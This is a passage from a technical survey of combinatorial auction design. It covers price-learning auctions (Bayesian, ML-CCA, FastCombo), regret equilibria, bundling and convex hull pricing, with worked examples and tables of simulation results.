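The auctioneer can check this condition without knowing $v$. For example, a bidder who asks for A alone at prices (2, 2) can't ask for A and B at (4, 4). The full rule, named GARP after the generalised axiom of revealed preference, applies the same test to chains of more than two rounds. Answers pass if and only if some fixed valuation would make all of them truthful. Abernethy and colleagues prove that their convergence bound holds under this rule even if bidders otherwise answer as they like. They also show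 that without such a rule, the best prices in hindsight can keep oscillating even with one item and two bidders.

A valuation that fits a bidder's answers may not be the bidder's true valuation. In the example with two copies, bidder 1 can ask for one copy in every round and pass the test, because a bidder who had no use for a second copy would do the same. Under that valuation, the price of zero clears the market, the clearing gap is zero and the allocation is efficient. Under bidder 1's true values, the same allocation loses 4 of the available value of 20. Clearing prices therefore guarantee efficiency only under the valuations inferred from the answers.

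Ausubel's auction changes what bidders pay so that they no longer gain from such understatement. A bidder receives each unit at the price at which its rivals stop competing for it. In the same example, bidder 2 never asks for more than one copy, so bidder 1 gets one copy at a price of zero and the other at 6, when bidder 2 drops out. Truthful bidding now gives bidder 1 a utility of 14, compared with 10 if it asks for only one copy. With gross substitutes, truthful bidding by everyone is an ex post equilibrium. However, exact Vickrey payments may require a separate run of the auction without each bidder, and Ausubel acknowledges the criticism that this takes too much communication. Fujishige and Yang's *A Universally Efficient Dynamic Auction for All Unimodular Demand Types* proposes a strategy-proof auction that also covers the patterns of complements for which total unimodularity guarantees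 clearing prices.

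## Learning bidders' values to find the prices faster

The subgradient rule needs a new round of bidding for every price adjustment. An auctioneer can avoid most of these rounds by estimating each bidder's valuation from its past answers and using the estimates to adjust prices. The auctioneer shows bidders only the resulting prices, uses their answers to improve the estimates, and repeats the process. In simulations, such auctions often clear small markets in fewer than ten rounds.

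### Minimising the objective on estimated values

The auctioneer has a current estimate $\hat v_i$ of each bidder $i$'s valuation. Between rounds, the auctioneer looks for prices that minimise $W(p, \hat v)$. This search also needs demand queries, but a computer answers them from the estimates, so the search can take hundreds of steps without querying the bidders. If the estimates were exact and clearing prices existed, the resulting prices would clear the market.

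Estimates that are slightly wrong give prices that are slightly wrong. Suppose every estimated value is within $\delta$ of the true one. Each bidder's indirect utility then changes by at most $\delta$ when we replace the true valuation by the estimate, so $W$ changes by at most $n\delta$ at any prices. Let $\hat p$ minimise $W$ on the estimates and $p^*$ minimise it on the true values. Then

$$W(\hat p, v) \le W(\hat p, \hat v) + n\delta \le W(p^*, \hat v) + n\delta \le W(p^*, v) + 2n\delta .$$

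In a market with clearing prices, the clearing gap at $\hat p$ is therefore at most $2n\delta$.

Inaccurate estimates can also produce prices that clear the market exactly. In market S, bidder 1 values A, B and the pair at 6, 4 and 8. Suppose the auctioneer estimates these values as 5, 4 and 9, and has the correct values of 5, 5 and 9 for bidder 2. With these estimates, one price list that minimises $W$ is (4.8, 4.2). At those prices, bidder 1 actually wants only A and bidder 2 wants only B, so the market clears. The auctioneer needs to know which package each bidder prefers near the clearing prices, but many of its other estimates can be wrong.

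A poor estimate of bidders' values adds rounds, but it cannot lead the auctioneer to accept prices that don't clear, because the auctioneer still tests prices against the bidders' real answers.

### Beliefs about values

Brero and Lahaie introduced this approach in 2018 for single-minded bidders whose packages the auctioneer already knows. The auctioneer describes what it believes about each bidder's value with a normal distribution and updates the distribution after every answer. Brero and colleagues extended the method to all valuations a year later. Their auctioneer looks for prices with a high score

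$$\mathbb{E}\big[ \exp\big( -\lambda \, ( W(p, v) - V^*(v) ) \big) \big],$$

where the average is over the valuations $v$ that the auctioneer considers possible, and $V^*(v)$ is the efficient value under those valuations. The expression in the inner brackets is the clearing gap.

If $\lambda$ is very large, the score is close to the probability that the prices clear the market. But some of the possible markets may have no linear clearing prices, and if none of them do, that probability is zero for every price list and cannot guide the search. A moderate $\lambda$ gives prices partial credit for nearly clearing a market. With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the tests, prices score 1 in a market they clear, 0.37 in a market where the gap is 1, and 0.05 where it is 3.

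To find such prices, the auctioneer alternates between two steps:

1. It draws sets of valuations at random from its beliefs. It keeps a draw with probability $\exp(-\lambda \times \text{gap})$ at the current candidate prices, and otherwise draws again.
2. It solves a linear program for the prices with the lowest total gap over the draws it has kept. These are the next candidate prices.

Most of the draws that remain after the first step come from markets that the candidate prices nearly clear, so the search concentrates on plausible markets where one price list works well. The researchers used 128 draws per step, though 16 were enough to match the 2018 auction.

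The researchers generated test auctions with 12 items and 10 bidders using the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite (CATS), a standard program for simulating such markets. They used four of its domains: Paths, Regions, Arbitrary and Scheduling. They compared the Bayesian auctions with a subgradient auction, which they gave a large advantage by running it with 100 different step sizes on every instance and counting only the fastest run that cleared. The table shows the average number of rounds in the instances that all the auctions cleared. A multi-minded bidder would accept any one of several packages.

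| Domain | Single-minded: subgradient | Single-minded: Bayesian, 2018 | Single-minded: Bayesian, 2019 | Multi-minded: subgradient | Multi-minded: Bayesian, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 8.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| Regions | 15.9 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Arbitrary | 21.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 27.4 | 9.7 |
| Scheduling | 11.9 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 18.8 |

The Bayesian auctions had their own advantage, because the auctioneer formed its first beliefs from the bids of other simulated bidders in the same domain. A government selling a new band of spectrum may have no comparable data.

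With multi-minded bidders the Bayesian auction was slower, and in Paths it did worse than the subgradient auction. This may be partly because it infers little from each answer. When a bidder asks for a package, the auctioneer concludes only that the package is probably worth at least its price. When a bidder asks for nothing, the auctioneer concludes that the packages it bid on before are probably worth less than they now cost.

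### Networks trained on demand answers

A bidder's answer contains more information than the Bayesian update uses. Suppose bidder 1 in market S asks for A at prices (4, 3). If the answer is truthful, A is worth at least 4 to the bidder, A is worth at least 1 more than B, and adding B to A is worth at most 3. The update uses only the first of these facts.

Soumalias and colleagues use all of them in an auction called ML-CCA, which replaces most of the price rule in a combinatorial clock auction. The auctioneer trains a separate neural network for each bidder to estimate the bidder's value for any package. The network's weights are never negative, so adding items to a package never lowers the estimate. The empty package always gets a value of zero. The researchers prove that a large enough network of this kind can exactly represent any valuation with free disposal.

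Training compares each of the bidder's past answers with the package the network would have chosen at the same prices. If they differ, the error is the difference between the two packages' utilities according to the network. For example, at prices (4, 3), the estimates of 5, 4 and 9 for bidder 1 give a utility of 2 for the pair and 1 for A. The network would choose the pair, but the bidder asked for A, so the error is 1. Training then adjusts the network to raise the value of A relative to the pair. The total error is zero only when every past answer is a best choice under the network's valuation.

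Demand answers give more information about differences in value between packages than about absolute values. In one test, the researchers trained a network on 50 answers from a simulated national bidder. The network's estimates for the packages the bidder had asked for were all off by roughly the same amount, but were otherwise almost perfect. A shared error doesn't change which of those packages the network ranks highest at given prices.

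ML-CCA begins with ordinary clock rounds, which supply the first training data. After that, the auctioneer finds each new price list by running the subgradient rule on the networks for 300 steps. The prices can go down as well as up.

### Why predicted demands should fit together

The researchers add a constraint to this search that the predicted demands at the posted prices must fit within the supply. Of the price lists the search visits that meet this constraint, the auctioneer posts the one with the lowest $W$. To reach such prices, the search raises the price of an over-demanded item at least three times as fast as it lowers the price of an under-demanded one.

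When clearing prices exist, the constraint doesn't rule any of them out, since at any clearing prices some choice of favourite packages fits within the supply. The constraint matters when no clearing prices exist, because $W$ treats excess demand and excess supply alike, while excess demand is worse for the auctioneer. If the market hasn't cleared by the last round, the auctioneer has to build an allocation from packages that bidders have asked for, counting each as a bid at its price in the round when it was requested. Requests that fit together already form an allocation, but conflicting ones may be impossible to combine.

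In one of the paper's examples, the seller has ten copies of a single item. Bidder 1 needs six copies, which it values at 6. Bidder 2 values one copy at 3 and five copies at 5. $W$ is lowest at a price of 0.5 per copy. Just below that price, the bidders ask for six and five copies, one more than the seller has, so the auctioneer can serve only one of them and creates a value of at most 6. Just above it, bidder 2 asks for only one copy, so the auctioneer can serve both bidders, which is the efficient allocation and is worth 9. $W$ is almost the same on both sides of 0.5.

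The constraint is a rule of thumb and can favor prices that lead to a worse allocation. In market F1, bidder 1 values the pair at 3 and bidder 2 values either item at 2. At prices (1.4, 1.5), their demands conflict, but the auctioneer can accept bidder 1's bid of 2.9 for the pair, which is efficient. At (1.6, 1.5), bidder 1 drops out, so the demands no longer conflict, but the allocation is worth only 2. In a full auction this would do little harm, since bidder 1's earlier bids for the pair remain on record.

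The constraint helped on average. In the one test domain where linear prices never clear the market, it raised efficiency from 92.06% to 93.12%. Without it, the predicted demands there could almost never all be met at once. In the other three domains, it made little difference to efficiency.

### Tests on simulated spectrum auctions

The tests used four domains from the Spectrum Auction Test Suite, with 100 simulated auctions in each and at most 100 rounds per auction. Global Synergy and Local Synergy both have 18 items and six or seven bidders. Single-Region is modeled on a British 4G auction, with seven bidders and three kinds of item, each available in several copies. Multi-Region is modeled on a large Canadian auction, with ten bidders and 42 kinds of item.

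The benchmark was a clock auction that raised prices by 5% a round from opening prices the researchers had tuned for efficiency. Efficiency in the table is the value of the final allocation as a percentage of $V^*$, using only the bids from the clock rounds.

| Domain | Cleared, ML-CCA (%) | Cleared, clock (%) | Efficiency, ML-CCA (%) | Efficiency, clock (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Synergy | 56 | 3 | 98.23 | 90.40 |
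| Local Synergy | 26 | 0 | 91.64 | 82.56 |
| Single-Region | 13 | 8 | 99.59 | 99.63 |
| Multi-Region | 0 | 0 | 93.04 | 92.44 |

ML-CCA did far better in the two synergy domains. In Single-Region, both auctions were close to fully efficient, and the clock auction's slight lead could easily be due to chance. Linear clearing prices never exist in Multi-Region, so no auction with item prices could have cleared it. ML-CCA's advantage there was only 0.6 percentage points, though statistically significant.

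The difference was larger with fewer rounds. With at most 50 rounds, the clock auction's efficiency in Multi-Region fell to 88.70%, while ML-CCA reached 92.11%, close to the clock auction's result after 100 rounds. In the two synergy domains, ML-CCA was more efficient after 50 rounds than the clock auction was after 100.

The differences narrowed when bidders could report their true values for every package they had requested. In Local Synergy, this raised ML-CCA to 96.39% and the clock auction to 91.60%. Some of the loss therefore came from the auctioneer valuing bids at the prices in each round, which can be far below what a package is worth to the bidder.

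Training the networks and finding the next prices took about 43 minutes per round in Multi-Region and under 7 minutes elsewhere. The researchers note that spectrum auctions typically hold no more than two rounds a day, so computing time was not much of an obstacle.

### Asking for values as well as favourites

Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2025) prove in *Prices, Bids, Values* that there are infinitely many markets in which no set of demand queries at item prices can raise efficiency more than slightly above 50%, even if bidders also report their true values for every package they ask for.

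For example, suppose the seller has ten copies each of A and B. Bidder 1 will pay 10 for seven copies of either item and three of the other, or 9.9 for five of each. Bidder 2 will pay 10 for eight copies of either item and two of the other, or 9.9 for five of each. The efficient allocation gives each bidder five of each, for a total value of 19.8. But at any item prices, bidder 1 prefers an uneven package to five of each, because one of its two uneven packages costs no more and is worth more. The same is true of bidder 2. Together, the uneven packages they ask for always exceed the supply of at least one item, so the auctioneer can satisfy only one bidder, for a total value of 10.

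A single value query, in which the auctioneer asks a bidder what a particular package is worth, would reveal what the demand queries miss. Starting with value queries is inefficient because the auctioneer doesn't yet know which packages matter and has to ask about random ones, and people find it hard to value packages they don't want. The researchers' hybrid auction therefore begins with 40 demand queries, as in ML-CCA, and follows them with up to 60 value queries. For each value query, a computer finds the best allocation according to the networks and asks every bidder about its own package in that allocation.

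Networks learn better from a mixture of demand and value queries than from either type alone. For one national bidder in Multi-Region, the researchers compared three networks by their average error on packages that the bidder would choose at random prices. The error was 0.044 (on a common scale) for the network trained on 40 demand queries and 20 value queries, 0.128 for the one trained on 60 demand queries, and 0.236 for the one trained on 60 value queries.

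Combining demand answers with value answers is risky because only the demand answers understate what a package is worth. Asking more demand queries can also make the allocation less efficient, even without any value queries. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 100 and bidder 2 values the pair AB at 3. At prices (2, 2), bidder 1 bids 2 for A and bidder 2 stays out, so the provisional allocation is efficient. If the next query uses prices (1, 1.9), bidder 2 bids 2.9 for the pair. This beats bidder 1's earlier bid of 2, so the pair provisionally goes to bidder 2 and the value of the allocation falls from 100 to 3.

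To protect against such losses when value queries begin, the auctioneer first asks each bidder for the value of the package it would win if the auction ended then. This records the true value of the provisional allocation. Another allocation can replace it only if its recorded value is at least as high, and recorded values never exceed true ones. Without this "bridge bid", efficiency in Multi-Region fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch, and recovering took 20 value queries.

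The table gives the share of $V^*$ that each auction lost. BOCA is an earlier auction that uses only value queries. Each learned auction was limited to 100 queries per bidder.

| Domain | Hybrid (%) | BOCA (%) | ML-CCA (%) | Clock (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Synergy | 0.00 | – | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| Local Synergy | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| Single-Region | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Multi-Region | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

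After its 40 demand queries, the hybrid auction needed only two value queries to beat ML-CCA's final result in every domain except Multi-Region, where it needed 34. Asking the value queries before the demand queries lowered efficiency by up to five percentage points.

Prices matter less in this auction. They help the auctioneer identify the relevant packages, but unless the market clears during the demand queries, the final allocation depends largely on values that bidders state directly. Each simulated bidder stated values up to 60 times, always without error. A real company might find that harder than choosing a package from a price list.

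### Choosing prices for the information they bring

The Bayesian auctions and ML-CCA choose each price list because it is likely to clear the market in that round, or to come close. Paul Tosta and colleagues prove that this can waste rounds, because prices that don't clear the market can still reveal which prices to post next. In their simplest example, there is one item and two bidders, and the bidders' values are one of three possible pairs.

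| Values of the two bidders | Probability | Clearing prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 to 2 |
| 4 and 3 | 0.35 | 3 to 4 |
| 6 and 5 | 0.40 | 5 to 6 |

A price between 5 and 6 is most likely to clear. If it fails, neither bidder wants the item, and the auctioneer still can't tell the other two pairs apart. The auctioneer then tries a price between 3 and 4 and, if that fails, one between 1 and 2. The expected number of rounds is $0.40 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.85$.

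Starting at 3.5 is slightly less likely to clear in the first round. But if it fails, the bidders' answers show which values they have, since both want the item when the values are 6 and 5, and neither does when they are 2 and 1. The second price then always clears, so the expected number of rounds is $0.35 \times 1 + 0.65 \times 2 = 1.65$.

The general proof extends the example to $K$ possible pairs of values, with separate ranges of clearing prices and probabilities that rise with the values. An auctioneer who always posts the price most likely to clear starts with the highest pair and works down, eliminating one pair with each failure, which takes $(K+2)/3$ rounds on average. Starting in the middle and halving the possibilities each time takes at most $\log_2(K+1)$ rounds, rounded up. With 100 pairs, the first method takes 34 rounds on average and the second at most 7, and the ratio grows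 without limit as $K$ increases. The auctioneer knows the true probabilities in both cases, so better estimates would not help.

The proof does not show that the loss is large in typical auctions, and even in the small example the size of the loss depends on the scoring rule. With $\lambda = 1$, the Bayesian score is 0.541 at a price of 5 and 0.531 at a price of 4, so the auctioneer starts at 5 and needs 1.85 rounds on average. With $\lambda = 0.1$, near misses count for more. The auctioneer then starts at 4, which separates the remaining cases just as well as 3.5, and needs 1.65 rounds on average.

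FastCombo, an auction proposed by Paul Tosta and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to whole auctions. A neural network sets the prices in millions of simulated rounds, and training favours price choices that lead to better results over the rest of the auction. The network receives the packages the bidders want, the limits on their values implied by their answers so far, and a running memory of past prices and demand. In the one-item example, all five trained networks learned to start with a price near 3.5.

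For larger markets, they tested on 5,000 CATS auctions per domain, each with 12 items, 10 single-minded bidders and at most 50 rounds. They also used linear programming to check how many of these auctions had linear clearing prices within the range that FastCombo can post. The round counts in the table are averages over the auctions that every method cleared.

| Domain | Clearing prices exist (%) | Cleared, FastCombo (%) | Cleared, Bayesian (%) | Rounds, FastCombo | Rounds, Bayesian |
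|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 72.28 | 68.74 | 71.28 | 6.59 | 3.45 |
| Paths | 97.48 | 95.10 | 95.46 | 7.95 | 4.54 |
| Regions | 96.22 | 94.23 | 95.54 | 4.80 | 3.32 |
| Scheduling | 99.90 | 97.59 | 98.36 | 4.64 | 4.86 |

Both methods cleared nearly every market that item prices could clear. The Bayesian auction from 2019 cleared slightly more of them in every domain, though the difference in Paths could be due to chance. It also used fewer rounds in every domain except Scheduling. So the advantage FastCombo had in the one-item example did not carry over.

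FastCombo's clear advantage is in computing time. It takes 5 to 35 milliseconds per auction to choose its prices, and the Bayesian auction takes roughly 300 to 900 times as long. But even at the top of both ranges, the Bayesian auction needs only about half a minute for a whole auction. A government that holds two rounds a day would gladly wait that long to save a round. The speed would matter more where software bids in many quick auctions. It might also matter in large markets, since Soumalias and colleagues consider the Bayesian calculations intractable even in medium-sized ones, but nobody has yet tested FastCombo there.

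FastCombo also must be trained separately for each domain, which takes 10 to 14 hours on eight processors. Each network works only for a fixed number of bidders and items. The method assumes single-minded bidders whose packages the auctioneer already knows, and it relies on their values, which the simulator provides, to recognise clearing prices.

### How often simulated markets have clearing prices

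The linear programming check gives the most direct evidence of how often linear clearing prices exist in simulated auctions. With single-minded bidders, they exist in more than 96% of auctions in three of the four CATS domains tested and in 72% in the fourth. Scheduling has the highest rate, 99.9%, probably because each bidder there wants a single block of consecutive time slots, which guarantees that clearing prices exist. The limit on the prices FastCombo can post may explain the remaining 0.1%.

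Auctions cleared much less often with multi-minded bidders. In the tests by Brero and colleagues, the best clearing rate of any auction fell from 98% to 59% in Scheduling, from 88% to 49% in Paths, from 77% to 47% in Arbitrary, and from 96% to 83% in Regions. These figures are only lower limits on how often clearing prices exist, because an auction can also fail by running out of rounds. Still, the theory leads us to expect a fall. A bidder who would accept either of two packages sees them as alternatives, while the items within each package are complements, and this mixture prevents clearing in market F1.

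ML-CCA's results are also lower limits, and perhaps loose ones, because the auction counts prices as clearing only when bidders' answers add up exactly to the supply. Linear clearing prices exist in at least 56% of the Global Synergy auctions, 26% of the Local Synergy auctions and 13% of the Single-Region auctions. The lower limit is zero in Multi-Region, which Soumalias and colleagues consider the most realistic of the four domains.

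## What item prices can achieve when none clear

When no linear prices clear the market, the auctioneer can still use the item prices that minimise the clearing objective $W$ if someone accepts less than the best they could get at those prices. By the gap identity, the bidders' shortfalls and the posted value of any unsold items always total at least the integrality gap, $L^* - V^*$. The total equals this gap when the allocation is efficient and the prices minimise $W$.

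In market F1, bidder 1 values the pair AB at 3, bidder 2 values either item at 2, and the minimising prices are (1.5, 1.5). If the auctioneer gives the pair to bidder 1, that bidder pays 3 and gains nothing, but no other package would leave it better off. Bidder 2 gets nothing, though it would gain 0.5 by buying either item. Both items sell, so the total forgone gain is 0.5.

In market F2, three bidders want AB, BC and AC respectively, each at a value of 1, and the minimising prices are 0.5 per item. If the auctioneer sells AB for 1, no bidder could do better at these prices, because each pair costs what it is worth to the bidder who wants it. The gap of 0.5 is the price of the unsold item, C.

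### Regret equilibria

Unsold items must be free at clearing prices, but C is not free in that solution. Duguet and colleagues keep this rule but allow some regret, which is the sum of the bidders' shortfalls. A $\Delta$-regret equilibrium is a feasible allocation with item prices that obey the rule and leave regret of at most $\Delta$. When $\Delta = 0$, the prices clear the market.

To find the least regret for a given allocation $a$, we apply the gap identity only to prices that are zero on the leftover items. The value of unsold supply then disappears, and regret equals $W(p, v) - V(a)$. A free item adds nothing to the value of the supply, however many copies there are, so minimising $W$ over these prices is the dual of a configuration LP without supply limits on the leftover items. Call that program's optimal value $L_a$. Then

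$$\text{least regret at } a \;=\; L_a - V(a) \;=\; (L_a - L^*) + (L^* - V(a)).$$

Removing constraints cannot lower the optimum, so neither bracket is negative. The first is the amount added by requiring unsold items to have a price of zero, and the second is the amount that remains even when $W$ is minimised.

In F2, suppose AB goes to the first bidder and C stays unsold. With no supply limit on C, the LP can assign BC and AC in full to the other two bidders, so $L_a = 2$ and the least regret is 1. Prices of (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this minimum. BC and AC each cost 0.5, so each losing bidder would gain 0.5 by buying. Half of the total regret comes from pricing C at zero.

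The auctioneer can avoid that 0.5 of regret by giving C to a bidder. Every item then sells, the price of C can stay at 0.5, and total regret falls to 0.5. But the bidder who receives C pays 0.5 for something it has no use for. This loss counts the same as a missed gain in the regret total, even though a bidder free to leave the auction would accept only the missed gain.

This step always works with free disposal, because the auctioneer can give all the leftovers to some bidder without lowering anyone's value. No supply limit then drops out, so $L_a = L^*$. The least possible regret therefore equals the integrality gap, and an efficient allocation with prices that minimise $W$ achieves it. Bikhchandani and Mamer's test is whether this gap is zero.

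### Charging the seller for unsold items

The rule that unsold items are free can also be relaxed to a penalty for pricing them above zero. If each item has its own seller, who has no costs and would like to sell every copy at any positive price, then the sellers' regret is the total posted price of the unsold copies. Duguet and colleagues multiply this regret by a weight $\tau$, add it to the bidders' regret, and look for the prices that minimise the sum. They prove that the minimum is $L - V(a)$, where $L$ is the value of the configuration LP with the number of unsold copies of each item multiplied by $\tau$.

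With $\tau = 1$, this is ordinary minimisation of $W$. With $\tau = 0$, the sellers' regret doesn't count, and the auctioneer can keep bidders away from an unsold item by making it very expensive. In F2 with C unsold, the minimum is $\tau/2$ for $\tau \le 2$ and 1 for larger $\tau$. When $\tau > 2$, the best prices make C free even if no rule requires it.

A finite weight is always enough. Any weight works if, for every item with unsold copies, it exceeds the number of further copies bidders could ask for divided by the number unsold. In F2 the largest such ratio is 3, because all three bidders could ask for C, though a slightly smaller weight would also work.

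Setting the prices of leftover items to zero after minimising $W$ can be much worse than choosing the prices and the allocation together. Suppose the seller has ten copies of one item and there are five bidders. Each copy is worth 0.1 to whoever gets it, but bidder 1 will take only nine or ten copies, and the others will take only ten. At a price of 0.1, no bidder can gain by buying. If bidder 1 gets nine copies, the only imperfection is one unsold copy worth 0.1. Making the item free raises total regret to 4.1, because bidder 1 would gain 0.1 from the tenth copy and the other four would each gain 1 from all ten. Keeping the price at 0.1 and giving bidder 1 all ten copies would clear the market exactly.

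### When the least regret costs welfare

Without free disposal, the allocation with the least regret may not be efficient. Duguet and colleagues show this with seven items and four bidders who can accept only the packages they want. Bidder 1 wants either EFG, valued at 1.5, or BCD, valued at 1. Bidders 2, 3 and 4 want ABE, ACF and ADG respectively, each valued at 1. Any two packages wanted by different bidders overlap, so only one bidder can win.

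| Winner and package | Total value | Least regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1, EFG | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Bidder 2, ABE | 1 | 1.5 |
| Bidder 1, BCD | 1 | 3.5 |
| Nobody | 0 | 4.5 |

If bidder 1 gets EFG, A is unsold and must be free. But all three losing bidders want A, so a high price for it would have deterred them all. If bidder 2 wins instead, A can be priced at 1, which removes the regret of bidders 3 and 4, but the change of winner reduces the total value by a third.

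With free disposal, the conflict disappears. The auctioneer can give all seven items to bidder 1 and charge 5/6 for A, 1/6 each for E, F and G, and nothing for the rest. This allocation is efficient and has a total regret of 5/6. Most of the regret in the efficient row of the table therefore comes from bidders who refuse to take items they don't want.

### How large the regret can be

The configuration LP limits the regret in markets with many more bidders than items. Some optimal solution has at most as many positive fractions as the program has constraints, which is $n + m$ for $n$ bidders and $m$ items. Every bidder needs at least one positive fraction, so at most $m$ bidders hold a mixture of packages. If those bidders get nothing instead, the remaining allocation is feasible and loses at most the value they could have received. With 20 items in many copies and 1,000 bidders, the integrality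 gap is therefore at most the sum of the 20 largest bidder values, counting each bidder's highest value for any package. As the number of bidders and copies grows, this sum becomes small relative to the total value of the allocation. With 20 items and 10 bidders, every bidder could hold a mixture, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

Some kinds of valuations also limit regret. Suppose there is one copy of each item, bidders have free disposal, and no bidder values two packages together at more than the sum of their separate values. Then $L^*$ is at most twice $V^*$, so some allocation and prices have regret of at most half of $L^*$. For submodular valuations, Duguet and colleagues use a known rounding algorithm to find an outcome whose expected regret is at most about 37% of $L^*$.

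When items are complements, the least regret can exceed the value of the efficient allocation. In the earlier example with ten bidders and 45 items, the efficient allocation is worth 1 and the least regret is 4. Duguet and colleagues prove that the least regret can also be this large when bidders route traffic through a network, even if each bidder needs only one path and can find its cheapest one quickly.

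### A welfare guarantee for any prices

An auctioneer who doesn't know $V^*$ can still use the gap identity to limit how much value an allocation could be losing, because $W$ is never below $V^*$. At any prices, the loss is at most the bidders' total shortfall plus the posted value of the unsold items. Milgrom and Watt (2025), in *A Walrasian Mechanism with Markups for Nonconvex Markets*, prove this for markets that also have producers with costs, and call it the Bound-Form First Welfare Theorem. They call each participant's shortfall a rationing loss and count the producers' lost profits as well. The usual first welfare theorem, that clearing prices support only efficient allocations, is the case where the bound is zero.

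Suppose an auctioneer in F1 posts prices of (1.6, 1.5) and sells B to bidder 2. Both bidders have what they want at those prices, and A is unsold at 1.6, so the allocation loses at most 1.6. The actual loss is 1. If the auctioneer instead sells the pair to bidder 1 at (1.5, 1.5), the bound is 0.5 and the actual loss is zero. No item prices can bring the bound for an efficient allocation below the integrality gap. In a market with a large gap, the bound therefore can't show whether an allocation is efficient or fairly poor.

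Milgrom and Watt use the theorem to analyse a mechanism in which buyers pay a fixed percentage more than sellers receive. Every buyer and seller gets a best package at the prices it faces. Production may exceed consumption, and the markup pays for the excess. In F2, if each item belongs to a different seller, buyers face a price of 0.5 per item and sellers receive 1/3, a markup of 50%. The first bidder buys AB for 1, which covers the payments to all three sellers, including the seller of C, whose item nobody uses.

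For larger markets, Milgrom and Watt start with a trial markup and solve a version of the market in which participants may take fractions of packages, with an extra reserve of each good. They then round each participant's allocation to a package the participant likes equally well, and use the reserve to cover any shortages this causes. They search over markups and find a small one at which the buyers' payments cover the sellers' receipts. Under their assumptions, both the markup and the percentage loss of welfare shrink in inverse proportion to the number of buyers.

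Goeree's *Yquilibrium* (2023) instead chooses the allocation and linear prices that together minimise the difference between welfare and its dual, which is the same principle as minimising the clearing gap. Milgrom and Watt object that participants may then receive packages they did not ask for, which gives them another reason to misreport.

### Leaving items unsold, or bundling them first

Keeping every bidder satisfied can lose a large share of the possible value in a small market. In F1, any item prices high enough for bidder 2 to be content with nothing are too high for bidder 1. The auctioneer can do no better than price bidder 1 out and sell one item to bidder 2, which yields a value of 2 instead of 3.

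Feldman and colleagues show that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of items, even without complements. For example, two bidders might compete for 20 items. Bidder 1 wants only one item and values it at 0.48. Bidder 2 values one or two items at 1 in total, and any larger number at 0.5 per item. The efficient allocation gives all 20 to bidder 2, who values them at 10. Bidder 2 already gets 1 from a single item, so it will buy the other 19 only if they cost at most 9 together. At least one of those 19 then costs no more than 0.474, so bidder 1 wants it too. Similar conflicts rule out every allocation that sells more than two items, so the best value at which both bidders are satisfied is 1.48.

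They propose that the seller combine items into fixed bundles before the sale and set a single price for each bundle. In F1, the seller can bundle A with B and charge anything from 2 to 3. In F2, a bundle of all three items clears at a price of 1. Both outcomes are efficient. Bundling removes the fractional allocations that kept item prices from clearing, because bidders can no longer buy part of a bundle.

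For any valuations, some choice of bundles and prices satisfies every bidder and preserves at least half of $V^*$. The proof is a simple procedure:

1. Bundle the items as in an efficient allocation, and price each bundle at half its value to the bidder who receives it there.
2. Let one unserved bidder at a time choose its favourite set of bundles. If it chooses several, merge them permanently, and send any bidder who held one of them back to the queue.
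3. If two bidders want the same bundle, raise its price until one of them gives up.

At the end, each original bundle that sold brings in at least half its original value. If a bundle hasn't sold, its price is still half its value, so its intended buyer must get at least that much utility from something else. Adding up payments and utilities gives at least half of $V^*$, apart from a small error due to the price steps.

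Bundling items cannot always preserve the full value of the efficient allocation. Suppose each of three bidders values its own item at 1 and the other two items together at 2.1. Giving each bidder its own item is worth 3 in total, but no item prices support that allocation. If one item is left unsold or two are bundled together, the total value is at most 2.1.

The seller also needs to know which bundles to make. The procedure starts from a known allocation and in general preserves half of that allocation's value, so it does little to help an auctioneer who hopes to use prices to find the efficient allocation.

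### Small mismatches between demand and supply

Another option is to let every bidder have a favourite package and accept that demand won't quite match supply. Nguyen and Vohra (2022), in *(Near) Substitute Preferences and Equilibria with Indivisibilities*, limit the mismatch by how strongly bidders see items as complements. They look at the switches a bidder makes between packages when indifferent, the same switches that determine total unimodularity. If no switch involves more than $\Delta$ items, counting both those gained and those given up, there are prices at which demand for each item differs from supply by at most $\Delta - 1$ copies. ($\Delta$ here counts items and has nothing to do with regret.)

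The bound does not depend on the number of items or bidders, whereas earlier bounds, starting with Starr's in 1969, grow with one or the other. The bound also holds for bidders with limited budgets, which the standard model excludes.

In F1 and F2, every switch involves two items, so the mismatch is at most one copy. At prices of 0.5 in F2, the auctioneer could satisfy the bidders who want AB and BC by finding a second copy of B. The extra copy would double the supply of B for a seller with one copy of each item, but would be negligible for a seller with 100.

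Nguyen and Vohra suggest that an organiser who knows $\Delta$ in advance hold back $\Delta - 1$ copies of each item and use them to fill any shortages. For students who take at most five courses each, $\Delta$ is at most 10, so nine reserved seats per course are enough. In a spectrum auction, licences within a region may be complements while regions are substitutes. If each region has at most three licences, $\Delta$ is at most 6, so holding back five copies of each licence is enough, but most spectrum auctions don't have that many to spare.

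With the spare copies, the auctioneer can also carry out the LP's fractional solution by lottery. In F2, that solution gives each bidder half of its pair. The auctioneer can draw one winner half the time and two winners the other half, with all bidders equally likely to win. Each bidder then wins with probability one half, and the average total value is 1.5, the LP optimum. When there are two winners, the auctioneer needs an extra copy of the item that is in both pairs.

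### Convex hull pricing in electricity markets

Operators of electricity markets face the same problem every day. A power station may have a start-up cost or be unable to run below some level of output, so the operator must decide which stations to switch on as well as how much each produces. There may then be no price at which every station maximizes its profit by following the operator's schedule.

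Convex hull pricing sets the price that minimises the stations' total lost opportunity cost, meaning the profit each could have made at that price minus the profit it makes under the schedule. *Copositive Characterizations of Convex Hull Pricing* (2026) credits the idea to Hogan and Ring and its formal treatment to Gribik, Hogan and Pope. Write $\pi_f(p)$ for station $f$'s highest possible profit at price $p$, $D$ for a fixed demand and $C$ for the cost of the schedule. The total lost opportunity cost is

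$$\sum_f \pi_f(p) - (pD - C).$$

$C$ doesn't depend on the price, so the operator minimises $\sum_f \pi_f(p) - pD$. This is the clearing objective with profits in place of bidders' utilities and a fixed demand in place of a fixed supply.

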